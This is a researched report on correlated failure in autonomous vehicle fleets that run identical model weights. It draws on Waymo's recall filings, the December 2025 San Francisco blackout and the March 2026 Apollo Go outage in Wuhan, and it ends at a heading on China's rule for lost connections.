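# Correlated failure in autonomous vehicle fleets that run identical model weights, and the effect of hardware differences on incident risk

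## How a fleet comes to share one driver

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do all the driving within stated conditions, replaces the driver. Operators usually load the same trained model into every car in a fleet, so a mistake in the model is present in every car. Several cars may then fail together more often than they would if each failed for its own reasons, which engineers call correlated failure. How much correlated failure to expect depends on how much the cars have in common, which in turn depends on what the ADS consists of and how each car gets its copy.

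Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet. The company reported 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). The fleet grew to about 4,000 by October (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026) and 4,488 by the end of November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). It operated in 15 US cities in August (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). Meeting the 2026 target would now require the fleet to grow by more than three quarters in a month.

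### From a traffic cone to the steering wheel

Suppose a Waymo car on a freeway at night approaches a row of cones that closes its lane. The cameras record the cones' colour and shape. The lidar measures the distance to each cone by timing the return of laser pulses. The radar also measures distance, using radio waves, which reveal speed as well and get through rain and snow better. A car of the sixth and newest hardware generation has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024), as well as microphones for sirens. Waymo (2026) described using lightweight machine-learned models at this stage to extract more information from each sensor.

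The readings then go to a group of neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine how it responds to any input. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the networks fit together. The first, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a list of objects (here, cones at certain positions), labels for what they mean, and "embeddings", long strings of numbers that hold details the labels leave out. It is built for speed because, as Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, milliseconds matter when something appears from behind a parked car.

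A second network works alongside it to interpret the scene as a whole. Waymo trained this vision-language model, which processes images and text together, with the help of Google's Gemini. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside the vehicle may be physically clear, so a list of objects gives no reason to stop, but the vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

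Both networks feed a third, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map of the surroundings and generates trajectories (paths for the car to follow). *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same arrangement as a system that takes in sensor data and text prompts and outputs driving actions and predictions. Older designs split perception, prediction and planning into separate programs with a narrow interface between them. Waymo's networks pass embeddings to one another and can train as a single system, although the company also keeps the explicit list of objects, partly to check the result.

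That check happens on board, where a separate validation layer verifies each trajectory that the networks produce. Further software turns the approved trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. Hand-written rules presumably handle a good part of this, though Waymo's account does not specify how much. The car at the cones should follow a trajectory that leaves the lane in good time, but an error early or late in the chain can prevent this. Waymo reported such a defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The report gives two causes for cars entering closed lanes: failure to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception error, and too much priority for avoiding other hazards, which is a planning error.

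When traffic cones leave no obvious way through, the automated driving system (ADS) can ask remote assistance staff, who answer questions from a distance but do not continuously drive the vehicle. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of them on duty at any time, or one for roughly every 43 cars. An agent may suggest a path, which the ADS can use or reject. Seven operators described their practice that winter in reply to questions from Senator Edward Markey. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes much the same division of labour for Aurora's driverless trucks. Karen Steakley, replying for Tesla, wrote that its staff may also take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

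All seven companies claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office doubts this, citing a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car. If the connection drops altogether, the ADS has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. This is the stable state, usually a stop, that an ADS seeks when it cannot continue driving.

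### One model in every car

The networks that Waymo trains first are too large for a car's computer, so its engineers use distillation, in which they train a smaller "student" network to reproduce what the large "teacher" does. The student's weights are a file of numbers, and any number of computers can hold exact copies of it.

The copies reach the cars wirelessly, without a workshop visit. Waymo began installing its freeway remedy on 16 June 2026 and told NHTSA that every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. Newly built cars receive the latest release. Maps and operating limits can change faster still. On 20 April 2026, Waymo changed both for 3,791 vehicles within the day to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo owns its cars, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled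 A Bunch Of Robotaxis* pointed out that it doesn't have to worry about owners who neglect their updates, unlike a manufacturer that sells cars to the public.

In the process that Waymo describes, an evaluation model called the Critic searches the whole fleet's logs for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the driving model on them, tests the result in simulation and releases it once its safety review is complete. Because this training is done centrally, a car that handles a junction badly does not improve on its own, and the eventual update also goes to cars that have never been near that junction.

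Operators have good reasons to use one driver across a fleet, and probably the strongest is that it reduces testing. Waymo (2026) wrote of billions of miles driven in virtual worlds when it presented its simulator, the Waymo World Model. A company with two quite different drivers would have to test both, and evidence for one would only partly apply to the other. Road testing would be divided too. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, so a release that stayed in service for ten weeks at that rate would gather about 40 million miles. If the fleet were split equally among four independent drivers, each would gather about 10 million, and rare faults would take longer to find. The company would also have to work out a repair four times instead of once.

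Ryan McNamara, replying to Senator Markey for Waymo, reported 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over the first 127 million driverless miles. That record covers many software releases, and very little of it comes from driving with the most recent weights. Waymo also builds its driver, its simulator and its Critic from one underlying model, and presents this as a strength because improving that model benefits all three. However, it seems possible that if the model represents a situation poorly, the simulations will omit it and the Critic will miss it too. Real driving and the separate validation layer offer some protection, but such a shared blind spot would be hard to find before release.

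### What two cars can have in common

The phrase "the same driver" covers several layers, and a fleet can share each of them or not.

| Layer | What it holds | How two cars might come to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the networks learned in training | One car has the new release and the other is still waiting for it |
| Other code | Trajectory checks, vehicle control, communications | The cars are different models with different brakes and steering |
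| Maps | Road layout, known closures, areas to avoid | The cars work in different cities |
| Sensor design | Number, type and position of cameras, lidars and radars | The cars belong to different hardware generations |
| Computer | The chips that run the networks | The manufacturer changed its chip between production years |
| Cloud services | Remote assistance, dispatch, data links | The cars depend on different support centres or phone networks |
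| Operating rules | Roads, hours and weather in which the car may drive | Only one of the cars has clearance for freeways |

Waymo's fleet at the end of 2026 mixes the fifth and sixth generations of its ADS. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* lists 29 cameras and five lidars for the fifth generation, and 13 cameras and four lidars for the sixth. The new cameras have 17 megapixels each, and custom chips now do work that used to take several components. Waymo fits the sixth generation to the Ojai, a van from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr, and is preparing it for the Hyundai IONIQ 5, under the heading "One driver, different vehicle platforms". Each generation forms a hardware class, a group of vehicles with the same sensor and computer design. Cars within a class still differ slightly in calibration, ageing and chip arithmetic, and these differences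 are called hardware variance.

A software fault can affect both generations, and Waymo's flood recall covered both. Its July freeway recall covered only the fifth, because only those cars were allowed to drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo did not state in either filing whether the two generations run the same weights.

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, without lidar, and have used successive computers designed by the company, including Hardware 3 from 2019 and Hardware 4 from 2023. A network that makes full use of Hardware 4 may be too large for Hardware 3, so two Teslas can run different weights even when their networks were trained on the same data.

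### Latent defects, triggers and human drivers

A Waymo car's encounter with a school bus shows how a shared fault becomes an incident. When an American school bus stops for children, it extends a stop arm, and other traffic must wait until the arm retracts. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo traced the affected software to its 20 August release. Cars had therefore carried the fault for about a month, but it had no effect on ordinary trips with no school bus in the way.

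Such a fault is a latent defect, meaning that it is present in every copy of the software but does nothing until a triggering situation occurs, in this case a stopped bus with its arm out. Correlated failure means that several vehicles fail together more often than independent failures would. This can happen here because the cars share the defect and the trigger is widespread, since buses collect children at about the same hour on every school day in every city. Because the defect is shared, one car's mistake at a bus is evidence about all the others. A mattress lying in the road is also a trigger, but it affects only the few cars that pass before someone removes it. The same defect can thus cause a few incidents at a time over months or many in one morning, depending on the trigger.

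Human drivers mostly fail independently of one another. McNamara names distraction, fatigue and impairment as the human errors that Waymo's system removes. One driver looking down at a phone, for example, does not make a stranger across town more likely to do the same.

Human drivers can still fail together, because they share their surroundings and a few limits of the human body. Fog causes pile-ups because human eyes cannot see the stopped cars ahead. On black ice, one car after another skids at the same bend. When a blackout puts out the traffic lights over half a city, thousands of people have to negotiate junctions by a rule they seldom use.

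Human drivers respond differently to the same fog. Some slow down early, some know the road, and some stay at home, so they don't all fail together. Cars with identical weights vary much less in how they respond, although they approach traffic cones or a bus at different angles, speeds and distances. Their shared failures can also affect a wider area than a fog bank in one valley, because the same defect in the weights is present in cars in both Phoenix and San Francisco.

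Sharing one driver does not make the average robotaxi more dangerous than the average human driver. A fleet can have far fewer crashes per mile than people do, even if more of its crashes happen on the same day.

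## Driving defects found in every vehicle

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in vehicles on US roads must describe it to NHTSA in a Part 573 report, named after the regulation that requires it. The manufacturer states how many vehicles the recall covers, what share of them has the defect, what happened and how it will fix the defect. Waymo's reports are most useful here for their chronologies, which give the dates and places of individual events.

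Waymo made at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026. Filings up to July 2026 cover six, matching the count in The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and two more followed on 19 November. Press reports differ on how many vehicles those two covered. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number from the June recall, and Rivers gives 4,488 for each.

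| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Share with the defect | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24E-013 | 16 Feb 2024 | 444 | 100% | A towed vehicle trailing at an angle | Software, 20 Dec 2023 to 12 Jan 2024 |
| 24E-049 | 10 June 2024 | 672 | 100% | A pole standing within the road | Software and maps, complete by 6 June 2024 |
| 25E-034 | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | 100% | Chains, gates and similar barriers | Software, 7 Nov to 26 Dec 2024 |
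| 25E084 | 10 Dec 2025 | 3,067 | 100% | A school bus stopped for children | Software, 5 to 17 Nov 2025 |
| 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | 100% | A flooded lane on a faster road | Operating limits and map changes, 20 Apr 2026; final remedy still in development in May |
| 26E035 | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | 100% | A freeway construction zone | Software, 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| 26E086 | 19 Nov 2026 | 4,488 | Apparently the whole fleet (Rivers) | A closed freeway lane | No freeway trips; software in development |
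| Second recall of that day | 19 Nov 2026 | 4,488 | Apparently the whole fleet (Rivers) | A police officer directing traffic by hand | Software, complete by 6 Nov 2026 |

Waymo reported that 100% of the vehicles had the defect in all six of the earlier reports. The figure may be much lower in a recall for a bad batch of airbags, since only some of the parts are faulty. Waymo's cars share their software, so the 100% refers to cars that carried the defect and does not measure how many malfunctioned. Waymo counted only the cars that it runs without a human driver.

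The number of cars in each recall rose tenfold in under three years, so ten times as many cars could now encounter the conditions that trigger a similar defect. In five of the eight cases, Waymo finished updating the cars between four days and four and a half months before filing.

### Why some defects cluster and others do not

The oldest of these recalls involved two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind wrongly predicted the pickup's movement and touched it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo described both contacts as slow and without injuries in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

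The second car used the same prediction software as the first. Only two of the 444 affected cars had a collision, because vehicles are very rarely towed in this position and only cars near this pickup could hit it.

Some triggers need so many circumstances at once that a second incident is unlikely. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over slowly in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision: the pole stood within the road, with no hard edge around it on the map; the perception system gave it a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of the harm that hitting it would do; it was in the car's intended path; and there was nothing beside it that the car would have steered around anyway. All 672 cars had the defect, and Waymo reported one collision.

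Gates and chains are much more common, and the cars hit them more often. In 2024 NHTSA asked Waymo about seven such collisions, and Waymo told the agency of nine more. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) dates the first of the 16 to December 2022 and the last to December 2024, an average of one every six or seven weeks. The filing gives only the range of dates, so two or three may have happened close together. They were probably spread out, though, because a chain across a car park entrance affects only the cars that try to go in.

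Floods are more worrying in this respect, because one storm can flood many roads in a city within an hour. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It correctly detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but then wrongly decided to keep going. Waymo began keeping its cars away from such roads that day, and NHTSA's record of the recall contains no second event.

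Those limits did not repair the software. In a letter that May, NHTSA noted that the remedy was still in development and required an amended report describing it. Such limits leave the defect in every car but keep the cars away from water, as long as Waymo can predict where it will be.

### Thirteen freeway incidents on three days

The freeway defect in recall 26E035 produced larger clusters. On 11 April 2026, one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone that road authorities had scheduled. Five more cars did something similar on 19 April. The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews incidents, began a series of meetings. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

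By 18 May the cars were back on freeways, and seven of them in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one Bay Area car, told reporters that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026). The committee met on 19 May and again restricted freeway driving, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to conduct a recall.

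Waymo described the remedy briefly in its first NHTSA filing, on 17 June, and in more detail in an amended filing on 2 July. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be inside one. Remote assistance staff can also do more to help a car that has entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

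The defect was in the cars for at least the two months between the first incident and the update, but the incidents that Waymo dated fall on only three days, probably because construction zones exist only at particular places and times. During a closure, every car that takes that stretch of road meets the same signs and cones from the same direction. If the model misreads the layout once, it will probably misread it for the next car as well. The incidents stop when the road reopens, even though the software has not changed. Both Phoenix dates fell on a weekend, when road authorities often schedule closures.

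Waymo did not report whether the five Phoenix cars used the same ramp or the seven Bay Area cars passed the same row of cones. Seven unrelated closures on one day would be unlikely. A faulty new release could also cause a sudden cluster, but Waymo did not mention one.

The April measures evidently did not prevent the events in May, possibly because they addressed the cars' information about closures but not their planning. Better information would help with the Phoenix cars' failure to recognise signs for planned closures. The Bay Area cars drove between cones, and the planning error in Waymo's report may have contributed. A car that knows about a closure can still enter it if it gives something else a higher priority.

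Thirteen incidents is a small number for a defect in 3,871 cars. It is also a minimum, because the committee considered "these and other events" and Waymo did not list the others. A simple formula separates the reasons why the number was low:

incidents in a day = N × e × f

N is the number of cars with the defect, e is the share that encounter the trigger before the company intervenes, and f is the share of those cars that respond wrongly. On 18 May there were seven incidents among 3,871 cars, so e × f was about 0.0018, or one car in 550.

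Most of the explanation is probably e. On any night, many cars are charging, parked or on city streets. The rest of the fleet is in other metropolitan areas and cannot reach a closure in the Bay Area. Closures last hours and the company reacted the next day, which limited how many cars could arrive.

The value of f is harder to estimate because Waymo did not report how many cars handled the same closures correctly. If f was 1, seven cars met the cones and all of them drove in. If f was 0.1, about 70 met the cones and 63 stayed out. Small hardware differences, such as in calibration or chip arithmetic, cannot change which cars come to a closure, so they could only affect the risk by changing f. If f was close to 1, those differences gave the cars little or no protection.

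### School buses before and after the fix

The school bus defect arose from the combination of two pieces of software that apparently had not caused it separately. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Its software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Because of this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to make room while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Testing either piece of software on its own could easily have missed the defect.

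Most cars received the release in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in how often cars passed stopped buses. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. The last car received it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo told NHTSA about 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and reported no collisions.

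Citations are a poor measure of how often the cars illegally passed school buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025), referred to 19 documented incidents in Austin alone. The city's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint that the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

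The behaviour continued after the fix. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the remedy (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The total number of these incidents is not public. Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

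The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the remedy was complete, and NHTSA's earlier investigation stayed open for nearly a year afterwards, so there was much more time for incidents to be recorded after the fix. The fleet was also growing. But a complete remedy would have prevented almost all of the later incidents. Either the hotfix did not entirely remove the original fault, or the cars had another fault with the same result. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the cause.

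A trigger can be present in every city every morning and still affect only a small part of the fleet. School buses stop in every city at about the same hour, but Waymo has not reported a morning when many of its vehicles failed at once. Each stop is short and involves only the few vehicles nearby, and the software also had to calculate wrongly that it was blocking someone. The incidents were therefore probably spread over many school days, with a few cars involved each time.

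### Closed freeway lanes again

About three months after the June update, Waymo cars were again driving into closed freeway lanes. Rivers counts eight incidents in the recall documents between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quoting the filing for recall 26E086. Rivers counts three more incidents on 9 November, when three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

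Some accounts date that three-car cluster to 5 November, but in the filing it comes a few days after the update. A cluster on 5 November would have been a reason for the update, whereas one on 9 November is evidence that the update did not work well enough.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles placed three such entries near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and described them as separate occasions, according to The Machine Record. If these are the same three cars, the accounts are compatible as long as the cars arrived at different times that day. This would be the same pattern as the towed pickup on a larger scale, because the trigger stays in place and what happens to the first car does not help the second avoid it.

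Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped all freeway trips in the week of 16 November, after California had banned them, and was still working on a remedy when it filed.

It is unclear whether the June defect remained after its remedy or a new defect has the same trigger. "Closed lane" covers many different scenes, including cones set wide apart, a ramp with only a sign, and a lane that police are closing as they drive. One of the autumn cars tried to overtake officers who were running a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. An update can teach the model many of these layouts and miss others, and every car will again have the same gaps.

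The other November recall followed a single collision. A Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall. An officer at one junction affects few cars, but police may direct traffic all over a city when its signals fail, and a similar fault could then occur many times in one evening.

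### What it would take for every car to fail on one day

A driving defect can make a whole fleet fail in one day only if every car has the defect, a trigger reaches every car that day, and nobody notices in time to stop the cars. In the formula, this means e and f must both equal 1.

The filings establish the first condition beyond much doubt. Waymo itself reported it six times, for fleets of up to 3,871 cars.

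None of the recalls describes anything close to a whole fleet failing at once. The largest group of failures that Waymo dated to a single day involved seven cars, which drove through a road closure on 18 May 2026 with no reported crash. The largest dated group of collisions is still the two involving a tow truck in 2023. Every trigger so far has been an object or scene at a particular place, so only cars that drive there encounter it. Because the fleet is spread over many cities and some cars are always parked, a trigger of this kind cannot affect every car at once, however severe the defect.

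The third condition is less reassuring. Waymo's response times varied widely:

| Trigger | Most cars dated to one day | How quickly Waymo acted |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, Dec 2023 | 2 | Too late for the second car, minutes behind; new software from nine days later |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Not reported | 38 days from the first known event to approval of the hotfix |
| Flooded road, Apr 2026 | 1 | Restrictions the same day |
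| Freeway closures in Phoenix, Apr 2026 | 5 | First review the next day, nine days after the first event |
| Freeway closures in the Bay Area, May 2026 | 7 | Restrictions the next day |
| Closed freeway lanes, Nov 2026 | 3 | Freeway trips stopped about a week later |

Acting by the next day is quick for a car company and limits how long a cluster can last, but it doesn't help cars that meet the trigger within the same few hours. The flood response was faster, but it followed a single event, and weather forecasts can help locate that danger. The response to the school bus problem took longest, perhaps because a car that moves off a little early looks much less alarming in the logs than one among construction workers. If a trigger reached the whole fleet in an afternoon, there is little reason in the record to expect that Waymo would stop the cars in time.

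The fleet has been protected mainly because its cars are in different places, which only helps against roadside triggers. A trigger could also arrive over the wireless link that all the cars share. Waymo's software updates have taken between five days and seven weeks to reach every car, which leaves time to notice a fault in the first few cars updated. Changes to maps and operating limits, such as the flood restrictions, can reach the whole fleet within a day. A mistake in such a change could reach every city just as quickly.

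## When a whole fleet stops at once

A fleet can also fail together when none of its cars makes a driving mistake. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first request confirmation from remote assistance staff that it is safe to go, and wait for a reply. This is sensible at a single broken signal, because a short wait does little harm and a wrong decision could cause a crash.

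In a blackout, hundreds of cars reach dark signals within the same hour, and all of them follow this rule. Requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. The cars wait at junctions, and traffic builds up behind them, including more robotaxis. A lost connection can stop a fleet more directly. If every car stops when it loses its link to the operator's servers, a failure that cuts off the whole fleet stops all the cars at about the same moment.

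In the earlier formula, incidents = N × e × f, f is the share of cars that respond wrongly to the trigger. For a defect in driving judgement, f depends on the software and the scene. When cars queue for help, f also depends on how many others are already in the queue. A rule that works well in a fleet of 300 can therefore fail in a fleet of 3,000, even if the code is unchanged.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

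A fire at a substation belonging to PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas. Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), using its own emergency records.

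| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:18 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation, where the first crew has to move a Waymo car to make room for others |
| 3 pm | Waymo begins calling cars back because some of its own facilities have no power |
| 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
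| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of stuck robotaxis reach the city at their highest rate |

The cars coped for about five hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March that the trouble came from the scale of the blackout as it continued into the evening, combined with the system's caution at dark junctions. The sun set shortly before 5 pm, and unlit signals are presumably harder to see at night, but Waymo did not mention this in its filing.

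Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Only 829 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so they stopped nearly twice each on average. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mistakenly gives the number of stoppages, over 1,500, as the number of stalled robotaxis.

Not all of these stops happened at dark signals, since Waymo's count also includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers. Even if all of them had, more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no such stop. But the count leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) objected that much shorter stops can cause long tailbacks when the lights are out.

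Over 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to go to the car and move it. SFCTA counts at least 63 of these retrievals, and Waymo's percentage implies at most 63, so the exact number is probably 63. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The city's records show that a few dozen stuck cars took up the time of people who had more urgent work. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. SFMTA believes the true numbers are much higher, because staff were too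 busy to record everything, but it acknowledges that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". The 7,000 crossings support his view. But Waymo had also designed the cars to wait for an answer, however long it took. Waymo wrote that it had introduced its confirmation checks out of caution when the service was new and was now adapting them to its present scale.

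### How the requests pile up

Nobody outside Waymo can reconstruct the actual queue because, as the Taxi Workers Alliance complained, the company did not disclose how many requests its cars sent or how long the answers took. Markey (2026) told NHTSA that all the companies he had questioned refused to reveal how often their remote staff step in. An example with assumed rates can still illustrate the mechanism.

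Waymo reported 70 agents and 3,000 cars in February 2026. If an agent needs one minute for each request and each car sends one request an hour, 50 requests arrive every minute. The agents can answer 70, so hardly any car has to wait. Now suppose a blackout causes 600 cars to send one extra request each.

| | Extra requests spread over an hour | Extra requests within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra requests per minute | 10 | 120 |
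| All requests per minute | 60 | 170 |
| Requests that agents can answer per minute | 70 | 70 |
| Longest queue | Almost none | 500 requests |
| Longest wait | Almost none | About 7 minutes |
| Time to clear the queue after the surge | None | 25 minutes |

The agents do the same amount of work in both cases. In the second case, the queue grows by 100 requests a minute for five minutes and then shrinks by only 20 a minute, because the agents still have to answer the usual 50.

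A long blackout is worse than this, because a car that gets its answer soon reaches another dark signal. The agents can handle only 20 extra requests a minute, so they can keep up with 600 cars in the blackout area if each sends no more than one extra request every half hour. If each car sends one every ten minutes, 60 extra requests arrive per minute and the queue grows by 40 a minute at first. The growth slows only because a car already waiting doesn't send another request.

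If the agents answer requests from all cities in order of arrival, a car in Phoenix that needs help with a blocked street has to wait in the same queue. The agents could answer urgent requests first, but they would need software to identify them. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that poor handling of the queue may have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone. It also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the third car in a line doesn't help until an agent has answered the first.

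By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as without power. Cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote assistance at a dark signal, according to Jain (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most important problems first.

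Marking the region should prevent most of the queue in another blackout, which is better than hiring enough agents to answer all the requests. But it only works for dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might send requests about rubble, burst water mains and people in the road, and no single message to the fleet could answer them all. A mark applied by mistake would also mislead every car in the district, as a faulty map change would.

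### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The cars stopped much more suddenly in Wuhan, where Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, has its largest driverless operation. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many Apollo Go cars there stopped in the road, some on ring roads and elevated highways.

Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They wrote in an official notice, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), that several cars had stopped in the middle of the road, that the preliminary finding was a system failure, and that passengers had left the cars safely and nobody was hurt. They gave no exact number of stopped cars. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system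 failure*, and the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives a range of 80 to 100.

The explanation that the cars lost their cloud connection comes from accounts other than the police notice, which did not mention it. An officer at the scene told Financial News (2026) that signals to around 100 robotaxis had cut out at the same time, and a customer service agent told one passenger that there was a network fault. In July, 凤凰网 stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this had triggered their "minimum risk strategy" of stopping where they were. FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not published a cause by 5 September.

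A lost connection is probably the best guess for why so many cars stopped at once, but a faulty command from a central server or a bad update could look much the same from the street. Apollo Go was already operating in 22 cities the previous October, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, but the reports concern only Wuhan. The failure was therefore probably specific to that city's service.

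Accounts also differ on collisions. 凤凰网 reported several rear-end crashes by drivers who could not avoid the stationary cars. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentioned online videos of cars that had been hit from behind. The police reported no injuries, which is compatible with minor collisions.

Stopping in a live lane of an elevated road exposes passengers to the traffic behind them and leaves them few ways out, even though a stop is supposed to be the safe choice when an ADS cannot continue. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but many thought it too dangerous to step out among moving vehicles. One person waited nearly two hours on an elevated road until traffic police arrived. Another pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time and had to call customer service more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*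 (2026). As in San Francisco, people who needed help had to queue for it.

Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April and resumed it at the start of August, but only in three districts away from the busy centre. Users in one of these, Caidian, could place orders but waited a long time for a car. The consequences also reached beyond Wuhan. In July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was authorising robotaxis again after a suspension of several months.

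Small differences between the cars would hardly have helped in either city. San Francisco's cars generally recognised the dark signals, so a car with slightly different camera calibration would have joined the same queue. In Wuhan, if the press accounts are right, something outside the cars made them stop.

### China's rule for lost connections

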